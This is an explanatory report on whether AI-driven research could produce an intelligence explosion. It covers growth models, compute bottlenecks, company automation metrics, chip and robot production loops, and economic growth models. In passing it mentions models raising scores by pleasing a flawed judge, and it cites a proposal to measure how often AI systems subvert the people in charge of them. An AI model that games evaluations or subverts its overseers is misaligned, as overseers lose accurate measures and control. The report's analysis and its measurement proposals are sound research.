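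Computing speed would thus become infinite after four years. The example assumes that each doubling takes the same amount of thought and that only thought takes time. Real chip research has needed more and more people and money, and engineers have to build and test each new generation of chips.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. The table shows computing speed, as a multiple of its starting value, in Solomonoff's example and in two versions of it where no round can be shorter than a fixed minimum.

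| Years | No minimum | Minimum of one month | Minimum of three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | Infinite | 64 | 32 |
| 5 | – | About 260,000 | 512 |
| 6 | – | About 1 billion | 8,192 |

For the first three and a half years, nobody could distinguish the three cases by speed alone. Once the rounds reach their minimum length, the growth rate stops rising, which prevents the singularity. Growth is then exponential, at 16-fold a year with a three-month minimum and about 4,000-fold a year with a one-month minimum.

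The minimum time per loop depends on what AI is improving. Ord's examples range from decades for a new way to manufacture chips to months for better initial training and seconds for a better "scaffold", the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. The fast loops don't avoid the problem, because each changes only a small part of the system. An agent could rewrite its own scaffold thousands of times a day and soon run out of useful changes, because the model inside it stays the same.

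Eth and Davidson considered whether AI could shorten the training of its own successors. If each generation made training faster, new generations would arrive sooner and sooner, and growth could accelerate until training reached some minimum length. Long training runs make very fast progress hard to imagine. In Chan and colleagues' example, efficiency would double about every two weeks once growth was ten times faster, so if each generation still needed three months of training, every new model would have to be about 100 times as efficient as the last.

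### Ord's phases

If each round improves AI by a roughly constant percentage and generation time has a minimum, Ord expects an intelligence explosion to go through four phases:

1. People do all the research, and AI ability grows exponentially at the pace they set.
2. AI takes over more of the work and shortens the generation time. The growth rate rises, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. AI does all the research, and the generation time approaches its minimum. Growth is exponential again, but much faster than in the first phase.
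4. Ability approaches a limit and levels off.

On this view, growth would stop accelerating once research could not be made any faster, possibly long before AI reached the limits of intelligence. AI's final level of capability could also be fairly low, because current neural networks may be much less capable than the best possible design, or because the first AI researchers may lack an ability needed to find a better design. Two intelligence explosions that began from different systems might therefore end at different levels.

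A period of rising growth rates would not show whether a singularity is coming. Ord shows that if some measure of AI ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, this pattern could continue forever without a singularity, although the standard model would suggest one. Whether a singularity occurs depends on the whole future course of the loop, and strong growth later can make up for weak growth now, or the reverse. He therefore suggests that AI companies report how long their generations take, especially in initial training and reinforcement learning. A falling generation time would show that the second phase had begun, though not how far it would go.

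### Whether the growth assumptions are too strong

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that predictions of an intelligence explosion depend on implausible assumptions about growth. He says that accelerating growth rarely lasts and that anyone who predicts it needs very strong evidence. He points out that ideas get harder to find and that the slowest part of the research can hold back the rest. He adds that exponential improvements in hardware have brought only linear improvements at tasks such as chess and Go. Genewein and colleagues agree that sustained accelerating growth is a strong assumption. They expect limits to produce an S-shaped curve well before any singularity, but say nobody knows when these limits would begin to matter in AI research.

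One reply is that the model already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, through β. This difficulty stops acceleration only if it grows faster than research effort, and estimates differ on whether it does. The argument about linear improvement is also weaker than it seems, because whether improvement looks linear depends on the scale, as with Elo ratings. Ord shows that replacing a measure with its logarithm does not change whether it reaches infinity in a finite time, because if a quantity grows without limit, so does its logarithm.

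Ord also replies that he doubts anyone in the field expects AI ability to become infinite. People who use these models claim only that growth could follow such a curve for a while, during which ability could rise a great deal. Human population growth is a precedent. The economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that the population's growth rate had risen roughly in proportion to its size for most of the last million years. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues extrapolated a curve of this kind and calculated that the population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. Growth began to slow within about a decade, and the population is now a little over 8 billion. The curve fit past growth well, but it could not be used to predict when the pattern would end.

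Thorstad is right to demand strong evidence from anyone who is confident that an explosion will happen, since estimates of the returns ratio fall on both sides of 1 and the best data are about chess. That demand is less effective against the claim that an explosion might happen, because the same estimates do not rule it out. Society could also face very rapid change without accelerating growth. Ord notes that if automated research made progress ten times faster and kept it at that rate, AI would advance as much each year as people alone would have advanced it in a decade.

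## What limits the research loop, and what has been measured

With λ = 1, the growth model predicts that 20 million AI researchers would make progress 4,000 times faster than 5,000 human ones. But it doesn't account for the AI researchers all having to share the same chips. To find out whether a new training method works, a researcher has to train some models with it. If the chips can handle only a hundred such tests a week, extra researchers can do little more than choose the hundred tests more carefully. When a shortage of computing power for experiments holds research back like this, however many researchers there are, it is called the compute bottleneck.

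### How much more labour can do with the same chips

Economists study such cases with a production function, a formula for how much output a combination of inputs yields. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use one in which research effort F depends on research compute K and on labour L, whether human or artificial:

F = (γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

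The weight γ sets how much compute matters compared with labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily a company can replace one with the other. If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If σ is zero, the two are like taxis and drivers, and a second driver adds nothing when there is only one taxi.

Suppose both inputs start at 1 and have equal weights, and the company then adds AI labour without adding chips. If σ is below 1, the exponent on L is negative, so the labour term shrinks towards zero as L grows, and F approaches

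(1/2)^(σ/(σ−1)) = 2^(σ/(1−σ)).

This limit is 2 if σ is 0.5 and 2⁴ = 16 if σ is 0.8. The table shows research effort as a multiple of its starting value.

| Increase in AI labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100-fold | 1.98 | 5.3 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000-fold | 2.0 | 8.3 | 32 | 266 |
| Million-fold | 2.0 | 14 | 1,000 | 250,000 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 16 | No limit | No limit |

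The 4,000-fold increase in researchers would therefore speed up progress by a factor of about 10 if σ is 0.8, and just under 2 if σ is 0.5. If compute had two thirds of the weight, the limit would fall from 16 to about 5 for a σ of 0.8, and from 2 to 1.5 for a σ of 0.5.

A tenfold speedup would still be dramatic, but it could not keep growing. Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below 1, software progress on a fixed stock of chips can accelerate without end only if ideas get easier to find as software improves, which they consider fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, the returns ratio must exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, the returns ratio multiplied by the weight of labour must exceed 1, so with equal weights on labour and compute, the ratio must exceed 2.

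### What companies' spending reveals

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the way AI companies responded to prices. Between 2014 and 2024, computing became much cheaper compared with researchers' pay. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, the two are probably easy to substitute. In the model,

ln(K/L) = constant + σ · ln(w/r),

where w is the wage and r the price of compute. If wages rose by 1% relative to the price of compute and companies then used 2.6% more compute per employee, σ would be 2.6.

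The data consist of 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek. The first estimate of σ was 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which would mean that AI researchers could largely make up for a lack of chips.

In a second version, Whitfill and Wu counted experiments close to the size of the largest models instead of counting calculations. If a company doubles its research compute but its largest model also needs twice as much, it can run no more of these experiments than before. The estimate of σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which is the case of the taxis and drivers.

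Both results come from the fact that companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. Calculations were getting cheaper relative to wages, so the growing share suggests that companies were willing to buy compute instead of labour. But the cost of a full-sized experiment was rising faster than wages, so the growing share also suggests that companies had to keep buying experiments even as they became more expensive.

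Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, the ratio that a news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of full-sized experiments never changed. Since the second version also holds training compute constant, the only remaining evidence about σ is how staff numbers moved with wages and chip prices. The ratio is also in doubt. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10%. Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote that paper, which calls their earlier findings inconclusive.

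Cunningham and colleagues would like AI companies to give teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare the results. A cheaper method would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. But their guesses could easily be too imprecise to distinguish between values of σ. With equal weights, doubling the researchers raises research effort by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 46% if σ is 2. After a thousandfold increase in researchers, the results for those two values differ by a factor of more than 100.

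### Getting more from each experiment

As in other sciences, more capable researchers might need fewer experiments. They could also stop failing runs early and try ideas on small models first. If a test a thousandth the size of the largest training run gives a reliable answer, the same chips can run 1,000 tests instead of one. In the second version of the model, a fixed saving like this doesn't remove the bottleneck, because human researchers already have it. But if AI researchers could learn ten times as much from the same chips as humans can, the limit at σ = 0.5 would rise from 2 to 20.

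Small tests do not always predict what happens at full size. The transformer's advantage over older networks grew with compute, so a small test would have underrated it. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case in which ability equals

min(A, T) · T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the compute used for training. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles ability from 50 to 100, but raising A any further does nothing until the company gets more chips. The stock of chips would then limit the use of new methods as well as the search for them.

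They also give a reason why this may not always hold. Developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected more compute every year. If their compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that suit the chips they have. AIs doing research would probably waste fewer experiments than people do, but nobody has measured the difference.

### The time it takes to train a successor

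Even when researchers know which improvements to make, they may have to train a new model before they can benefit from them. Suppose training takes 90 days, and a discovery makes it ten times more efficient. A company could then train an equally capable model in nine days, or spend 90 days on one with ten times the effective compute. It could also divide the gain and get 3.2 times the effective compute in 28 days. For a given efficiency gain, shorter training runs therefore mean smaller improvements between generations.

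Overlapping training runs would not solve this. A company could start a new run every month, but each run would use only the discoveries made before it began, and the overlapping runs would have to share the company's chips.

Some improvements, such as better tools or faster code for running a model, don't require a full training run, but each changes only part of the system. If two necessary processes each use one unit of compute and AI cuts one of them to a hundredth of a unit, the total falls from 2 units to 1.01, so the whole system becomes slightly less than twice as efficient. Some parts also have little room to improve. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until the parts that AI can't improve limit it.

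### Telling better from worse

AI researchers also need to know which changes are improvements, and chance alone can mislead them. On a test of 1,000 questions, a model that gets about half right will typically score 1.6 points above or below its true level. If AI researchers try 1,000 changes that make no difference, and chance affects each score separately, the luckiest version will score about five points too high. With a million useless changes, the error would be nearly eight points. More researchers will therefore produce false discoveries that look more convincing, unless they retest the top-scoring versions on fresh questions.

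Fresh questions also run out as models get better at answering them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that model scores on SWE-bench, a test of real software repairs, rose from the low single digits to near the maximum in two years. Scores on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce published research from its code and data, rose from about 20% to near the maximum in fifteen months.

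People can write harder tests only while they can still recognise a good answer. They need not be as capable as the system, because a mathematician can often check a proof she could not have found. But the value of a research plan may not be clear for years. AI systems could write the tests instead, though when models designed evaluations for METR's staff in November, the staff found none of them useful. Scores can also rise without real improvement if a model learns to give answers that a flawed judge rates highly.

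Scientists do not have a very accurate measure of good research either. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which separate committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. An AI system trained on such decisions would learn partly from chance differences between committees.

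The signal is much clearer when the goal is a faster program or a language model with lower loss. AI researchers may therefore make quick progress on such goals but little on harder questions. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which are useful in the wider economy. The software loop needs only narrow capabilities, so it could speed up without much effect on the rest of the economy.

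### What AI companies report about themselves

Anthropic and OpenAI published more detailed figures in 2026 on how much of their research they hand over to AI.

| Measure | Company | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code written by Claude | Anthropic | Low single digits before February 2025 | Over 80% in May 2026 |
| Code merged per engineer per day (2024 = 1) | Anthropic | 1 in 2024 | 8 in the second quarter of 2026 |
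| Speed-up of a small training program | Anthropic | About 3-fold in May 2025 | About 52-fold in April 2026 |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | Anthropic | About 26% in late 2025 | 76% in May 2026 |
| Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Anthropic | Under 1% in February 2026 | 26% in August 2026 |
| Agent working days per human working day | OpenAI | Below 1 before June 2026 | 3.1 in mid-August 2026 |

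The amount of code is the least informative measure of progress, because longer programs are not necessarily better. Anthropic itself says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The training test is more informative, since every model gets the same task and a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. But the starting program leaves a lot of room for improvement, and the goal and the measure of success never change.

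Anthropic also tested how well Claude chooses the next step in an investigation. The company picked 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher took an unhelpful detour, showed the models only the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. The best model won 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. On 127 other moments, when the researcher made a strong move, the models won only about 20% of the time. If the two kinds of moment were equally common, the best model would win about 42% of the time. It is unclear how much the judge favoured ideas like its own.

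In another experiment, AI agents looked for ways in which a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. Anthropic scored each method by how much of the gap between the weak supervisor's results and the strong model's best results it closed. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. The agents proposed and designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring. The agents also had perhaps ten times as many working hours as the two researchers, and their method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

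The 26% figure comes from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which the company introduced in September. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale, which Epoch AI developed. It runs from AL0, for work without AI, to AL5, for work that AI does entirely by itself. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

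IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic built the index. The company collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 types at the most specific level. Claude investigated how people and AI did each type of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the level of automation. The rise since February is too large to be explained by a small measurement error, but outsiders can't check the ratings, and two copies of one model may share the same bias.

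OpenAI announced in the same month that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of agent work a day at customer prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Experiments per researcher reached a record, although OpenAI also had much more compute than the year before.

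The 3.1 agent working days measure how long agents ran, not how much useful work they did. Agents needed at least one human intervention in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of their output concerned high-level planning. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more and more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and says compute may become a more important limit as others disappear.

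### Research without an answer key

Kirgis and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could do a whole research project. They gave an agent the main question of a good paper that was not yet public, then asked an author of the paper to grade the agent's answer like a conference submission. The agent could not look up the findings, and the grader had spent months on the same question.

They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS. One studied the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other looked for a way to detect when a model for tabular data is given data that differs from what it was meant for. Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, internet access, chips for experiments and $3,000 to spend on running AI models.

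The agents did all the engineering without help. They read the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors. But the papers received scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The collaborators had estimated a 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance.

The agents' first ideas resembled those of the human authors, but the agents tested them on small, artificial or hand-picked data and gave up too soon. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other discarded six approaches within fourteen hours, with 110 hours left, and wrote a paper arguing that no method of the kind it sought could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded it, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Both agents spent less than half of their money.

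The agents also had AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human experts later criticised. The agents' own reviewer accepted none of their drafts, and the agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims instead of starting again. The AI reviewers were better at judging papers than the agents were at writing them, so developers might be able to use such reviews as a training signal. But both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the reviewers can recognise a good paper or would reject any paper.

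Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found nearly all the same failures. The model spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly trying out ideas, and had little left to test the best one properly.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they read. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the team were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had deliberately limited that model's ability to do advanced AI research. Stronger models have come out since. The result is good evidence that in mid-2026 an agent could do the engineering of a research project and still fail at the research, but poor evidence about how long this will last.

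How much this failure matters depends on what drives AI progress. Anthropic argues that new ideas on the scale of the transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from enlarging a system, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, agents could greatly speed up AI development without much judgement. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of the work at leading companies depends on open-ended research. If a large part does, people would still limit how fast AI improves, however quickly agents carried out their instructions.

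### From a share of the work to a gain in speed

Anthropic's index shows how much of the work AI does, but not how much faster the work goes. Even if Claude's 26% were a share of working time and those tasks took no time at all, the remaining 74% would limit the gain to

1 / 0.74 ≈ 1.35 times.

This is Amdahl's law again, and it ignores the help Claude gives with the remaining tasks. Researchers can also move to the work that AI can't do. If more of one kind of work can partly make up for too little of another, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks, the limit is 1/0.74², or about 1.8.

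*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a model of this kind to separate two effects of better AI. Greater efficiency lets the same chips supply more AI labour, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. Under Amdahl's law, cutting that share from 10% to 5% would raise the maximum gain from tenfold to twentyfold, but doubling efficiency would leave the maximum unchanged. The model leaves out the need for compute to run experiments, which could lower the maximum.

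Anthropic's estimates of the actual gain vary. In March 2026, 130 of its research staff estimated how much they produced with its newest model compared with no AI. The median answer was about four times as much, which Anthropic considers somewhat too high. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Both figures could be right, since a researcher can finish her own tasks four times faster while the company waits for training runs, reviews and decisions. Anthropic reports that human review of code has already become a bottleneck.

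Staff surveys are weak evidence. The developers in METR's earlier trial were wrong even about whether AI had sped them up. Anthropic based the case in its February risk report partly on an earlier staff survey. METR (2026) reviewed that case and found that the survey provided little evidence because of its size, its wording and the difficulty of such estimates. METR also said that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI might speed up research before it could do all of the research itself.

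Cunningham and colleagues try to calculate how large the gain would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They multiply three quantities:

return to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of ln(efficiency) > 1.

For the first, they use 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. For the third, they use 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. The condition then becomes

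1 × gain × 6.5 > 1, or gain > 0.15.

Each extra point would have to raise research effort by about 15%. A doubling of efficiency would then roughly double research effort, which is just enough to produce the next doubling in the same time. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

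The best available figures suggest a smaller gain. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI did little or nothing to speed up engineering. The staff's estimate of a fourfold gain would mean that each point added about 9%, since 1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4. Anthropic's August report suggests that research became at most twice as fast, in which case each point added no more than about 4%.

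These averages could hide a recent change. If research speed had doubled entirely during the last four of the 16 points, each of those four would have added 19%, which is above the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate in which algorithmic efficiency grows 10-fold a year instead of 3-fold. With the same growth in research inputs, that would lower the threshold to about 7%, which is less than the 9% implied by the staff survey. The calculation therefore gives a reason to think that the loop was not yet sustaining itself in 2026, but it can't show how far the loop was from doing so.

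Chan and colleagues also conclude that AI's contribution to research has not reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, but they think newer systems are probably getting close. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that AI researchers are noticeably more productive, though probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration.

### Better measurements

Most of this evidence comes from companies that choose what to publish. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, finds that the existing evidence is not enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research. It adds that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

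*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies and independent organisations track how researchers spend their time, how much research spending goes on capital instead of staff, and how often AI systems subvert the people in charge of them. For example, if researchers spent less time writing code and more time checking it, that could reveal a new bottleneck that measuring the amount of code would miss. The metrics would also help show whether automation speeds up AI safety work as much as capabilities work. Mint reports that in one week in July, safety work received about 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development, and about 12% of the part used by AI-driven research.

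Cunningham and colleagues would most like to know how fast algorithms improve inside AI companies, how much companies spend on each input to research, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Spending on AI labour may already be changing quickly. They cite OpenAI's July statement that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, but OpenAI did not give the share itself. A rise from 0.01% to 1% would leave nearly all the compute for experiments, while a rise from 0.3% to 30% would mean that the agents had begun to compete with experiments for chips.

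## Chips, factories and investment

A company whose AI researchers run short of computing power needs better chips or more of them, and AI could help with both. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes two feedback loops outside software. In the chip-technology loop, AI improves the design and manufacture of chips, so the same factories produce more computing power. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories. The extra computing power is used to train better AI and run more of it, and that AI does the next round of work. Both loops are slower than the software loop because each round involves making physical objects.

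### Better chips from the same factories

The chip-technology loop needs research and design work. At present, that work comes from staff at companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds the machines that print their circuits. Their work produces chips that do more calculations per second, per dollar or per joule.

A factory can start making a new chip design within weeks, but replacing the existing chips takes much longer. Davidson and colleagues note that Nvidia's revenue from AI chips has doubled about every 12 months. At that rate, a year's production roughly equals all earlier production. Suppose the world's AI chips supply 100 units of computing power, and engineers design a chip that is twice as fast. After a year of production, the total is 100 + 200 = 300 units, compared with 200 if factories had kept making the old design.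 Doubling the speed of new chips has therefore raised total computing power by only half. A single AI company could benefit sooner by buying a larger share of the new chips.

Some improvements take even longer. If ASML finds a better way to print circuits, it has to build new machines, and chip makers have to install them before they can use it.

In *PrefixRL* (2021), Rajarshi Roy and colleagues at Nvidia trained a program to design adders, the small circuits on a chip that add two numbers. The program changed a circuit one element at a time and earned a reward when design software showed that the new version was smaller or faster. Its best 64-bit adder was as fast as one from a leading commercial design tool and took up 25% less area. Nvidia later reported that its Hopper chips contained nearly 13,000 circuits designed by AI.

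Making an adder 25% smaller saves a much smaller share of the whole chip's area. If such circuits took up 4% of the chip, the improvement would free 1% of it. By comparison, the computing power that a dollar buys has grown by about 50% a year. People also chose the type of circuit and the goal. AI has helped to design the chips that run AI, but this example is far from a self-sustaining loop.

### More factories

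The chip-production loop needs physical work as well as thought. Robots would have to mine the materials, build the factories and power plants, and run them. The slowest step is building a new chip factory, which takes years. TSMC started building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and began mass production there in late 2024.

The feedback loop in which robots build factories and more robots is slow but potentially strong. Twice as many robots can build twice as many factories and robots, unless raw materials become harder to extract. If the robots also improve, output more than doubles. The software loop, by contrast, may slow down as ideas get harder to find.

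*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) estimates how fast robots could multiply. American manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using about $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If all that output consisted of new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could shorten this to a year or less.

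They also consider a $100,000 robot that does the work of six American labourers, each earning $40,000 a year, because it never stops and is more productive than average. It would pay for itself in five months. But so many robots would require new factories, and building them quickly would be expensive, so they raise this estimate to about a year too.

Growth could then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Judging by other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double one to five times for each doubling of the growth rate. If the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, the first three doublings take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and so on. The doubling time would fall to about a week within six years, or in about ten years if the growth rate doubled after every five doublings instead. Davidson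 and Hadshar consider doubling times of days or weeks physically possible, since fruit flies can multiply that fast.

This calculation assumes that everything the robots need gets cheaper at a similar rate. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that if one kind of machine got cheaper more slowly, it would hold back the rest. Chip factories are a likely bottleneck because they are among the most complex in the world.

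In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. A new robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China at best, and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest components are precision reducers, gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Even if every reducer now produced went into humanoid robots, manufacturers could make only about 500,000 robots a year.

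Denain and Rivière ask what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. They consider it plausible that production would reach 5 to 10 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030. Growing from the 200,000 a year they expect in 2027 to 10 million would mean doubling output about every six months. That is faster than Davidson and Hadshar's estimate, but it starts from a tiny base and draws on existing car factories and suppliers. Ten million robots working day and night might replace 30 million people, less than 1% of the world's workers. Denain and Rivière assume that people manage the expansion, and they don't account for robots building robots, so AI could make the expansion faster.

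### How far the hardware loops could go

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) measures the room for better chips by their energy efficiency. Current kinds of chip could become about 200 times more efficient. Beyond that, Landauer's principle allows at most 3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures per joule. If one calculation with 8-bit numbers erases about ten bits, the limit is

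3 × 10²⁰ ÷ 10 = 3 × 10¹⁹ calculations per joule.

Chips in early 2025 reached about 10¹³, so the limit was about 3 million times higher. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, might exceed it.

Energy limits the number of chips. Forethought estimates that AI chips used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity and that this share could rise about 100-fold. Solar power on Earth could raise the total energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these increases would allow about 300,000 times as much energy for AI. Capturing all the sun's output in space would multiply that by about a billion.

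| | Chip technology | Chip production |
|---|---|---|
| Work that AI takes over | Research and design | All work, including physical work |
| Step that sets the pace | Printing a new stock of chips | Building new chip factories |
| Time for one round | Many months | Years |
| Chance that the loop accelerates on its own | About 65% | About 80% |
| Room for growth | About a million-fold | About 100,000-fold on Earth |

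The chances in the table are rough judgements by Davidson and colleagues, who left out obstacles such as regulation and war. For chip technology, they rely on a historical returns ratio of about 5, similar to the one for chip density, but they expect a lower ratio if AI contributes only thinking.

Under one rough conversion, a thousandfold increase in effective compute is about equivalent to the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. On that basis, better chips could provide about two such steps, and making more chips on Earth could provide nearly two more.

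The limit for chip production is very distant. People now use about 2 × 10¹³ watts, so 3,000 times as much would be 6 × 10¹⁶ watts, or about 30% of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Governments would probably stop the expansion long before that. The 200-fold improvement possible within current technology is a more practical guide. If energy efficiency rose 1.5-fold a year, that improvement would take about 13 years.

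### The money loop

Chips and factories cost money. AI's owners spend part of the revenue it earns on more computing power, which they use to produce more capable AI that can earn more.

Suppose each dollar's worth of chips earns $1 a year. Half goes on electricity, staff and other costs, and the company spends the other half on new chips. If a fifth of its chips wear out or become obsolete each year, its stock changes by a factor of

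0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3

a year. To grow 2.5-fold a year, the recent trend in hardware spending, each dollar of chips would have to earn $3.40, since 0.8 + 0.5 × 3.40 = 2.5. Otherwise, the company needs outside investors who expect larger profits later. More capable AI can earn more per chip, but competition between AI companies pushes prices down. The loop therefore depends on whether AI becomes more valuable faster than it becomes cheaper.

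Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is an attempt to model this loop for the whole world economy. It has three main blocks:

1. The first turns investment into effective compute. Money buys chips and data centres and pays for research into better hardware and algorithms. Research has diminishing returns, and expanding very quickly costs extra.
2. The second turns effective compute into work. More compute for training lets AI do a larger share of all tasks, and more compute for running it supplies more "digital workers" for those tasks.
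3. The third combines digital workers with people, machinery and natural resources to produce output. An imaginary planner divides the output between consumption, ordinary investment and AI, aiming for the highest consumption over time. The AI share goes back into the first block.

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that economic growth in the model they use can exceed 20% a year once AI can do just 30% of tasks. World output has recently grown by about 3% a year.

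The result depends most on the assumption that AI software can fully replace human labour in any task, given enough compute. Software can't repair a roof without a robot, and Epoch AI admits that this assumption leads to unrealistic predictions. Potlogea and Ho also call the default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 far too aggressive. When they added obstacles such as uncertain investors and workers who cannot change jobs, but not the need for robots to do physical work, growth was still 12% a year with 40% of tasks automated.

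The model also doesn't match actual investment. Its optimal investment in AI for 2025 is $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output. Early that year, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta planned to spend about $320 billion in total, not all of it on AI. Potlogea and Ho see the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little, since workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year and AI could capture much of that. They concede that investors may know something that isn't in the model. The planner in the basic version also knows exactly how much automation each investment will bring, which no real investor does.

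### The tasks that are hardest to automate

Many economists expect much slower growth. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued that essential tasks that are hard to improve can hold back the whole economy, however productive the rest becomes. For example, machines made food so cheap that farming is now a small part of rich economies, and further gains in farming hardly raise total output. People spend more of their income on services such as health care and education, where productivity has grown slowly. Economists call this a Baumol effect, after William Baumol.

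Suppose AI does a share s of all tasks in unlimited amounts, and the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below 1, output can rise at most by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(1/(1−σ)),

provided that machinery and materials keep pace. GATE's default setting corresponds to a σ of about 0.61.

| Share of tasks automated | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 (GATE) |
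|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | About 350 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | About 120,000 |

The table shows that GATE's result is compatible with strong bottlenecks. With 30% of tasks automated, output can rise at most 2.5-fold. But an economy that grows by 20% a year takes five years to grow 2.5-fold, so growth could be that fast for years and then stop until AI took over more tasks.

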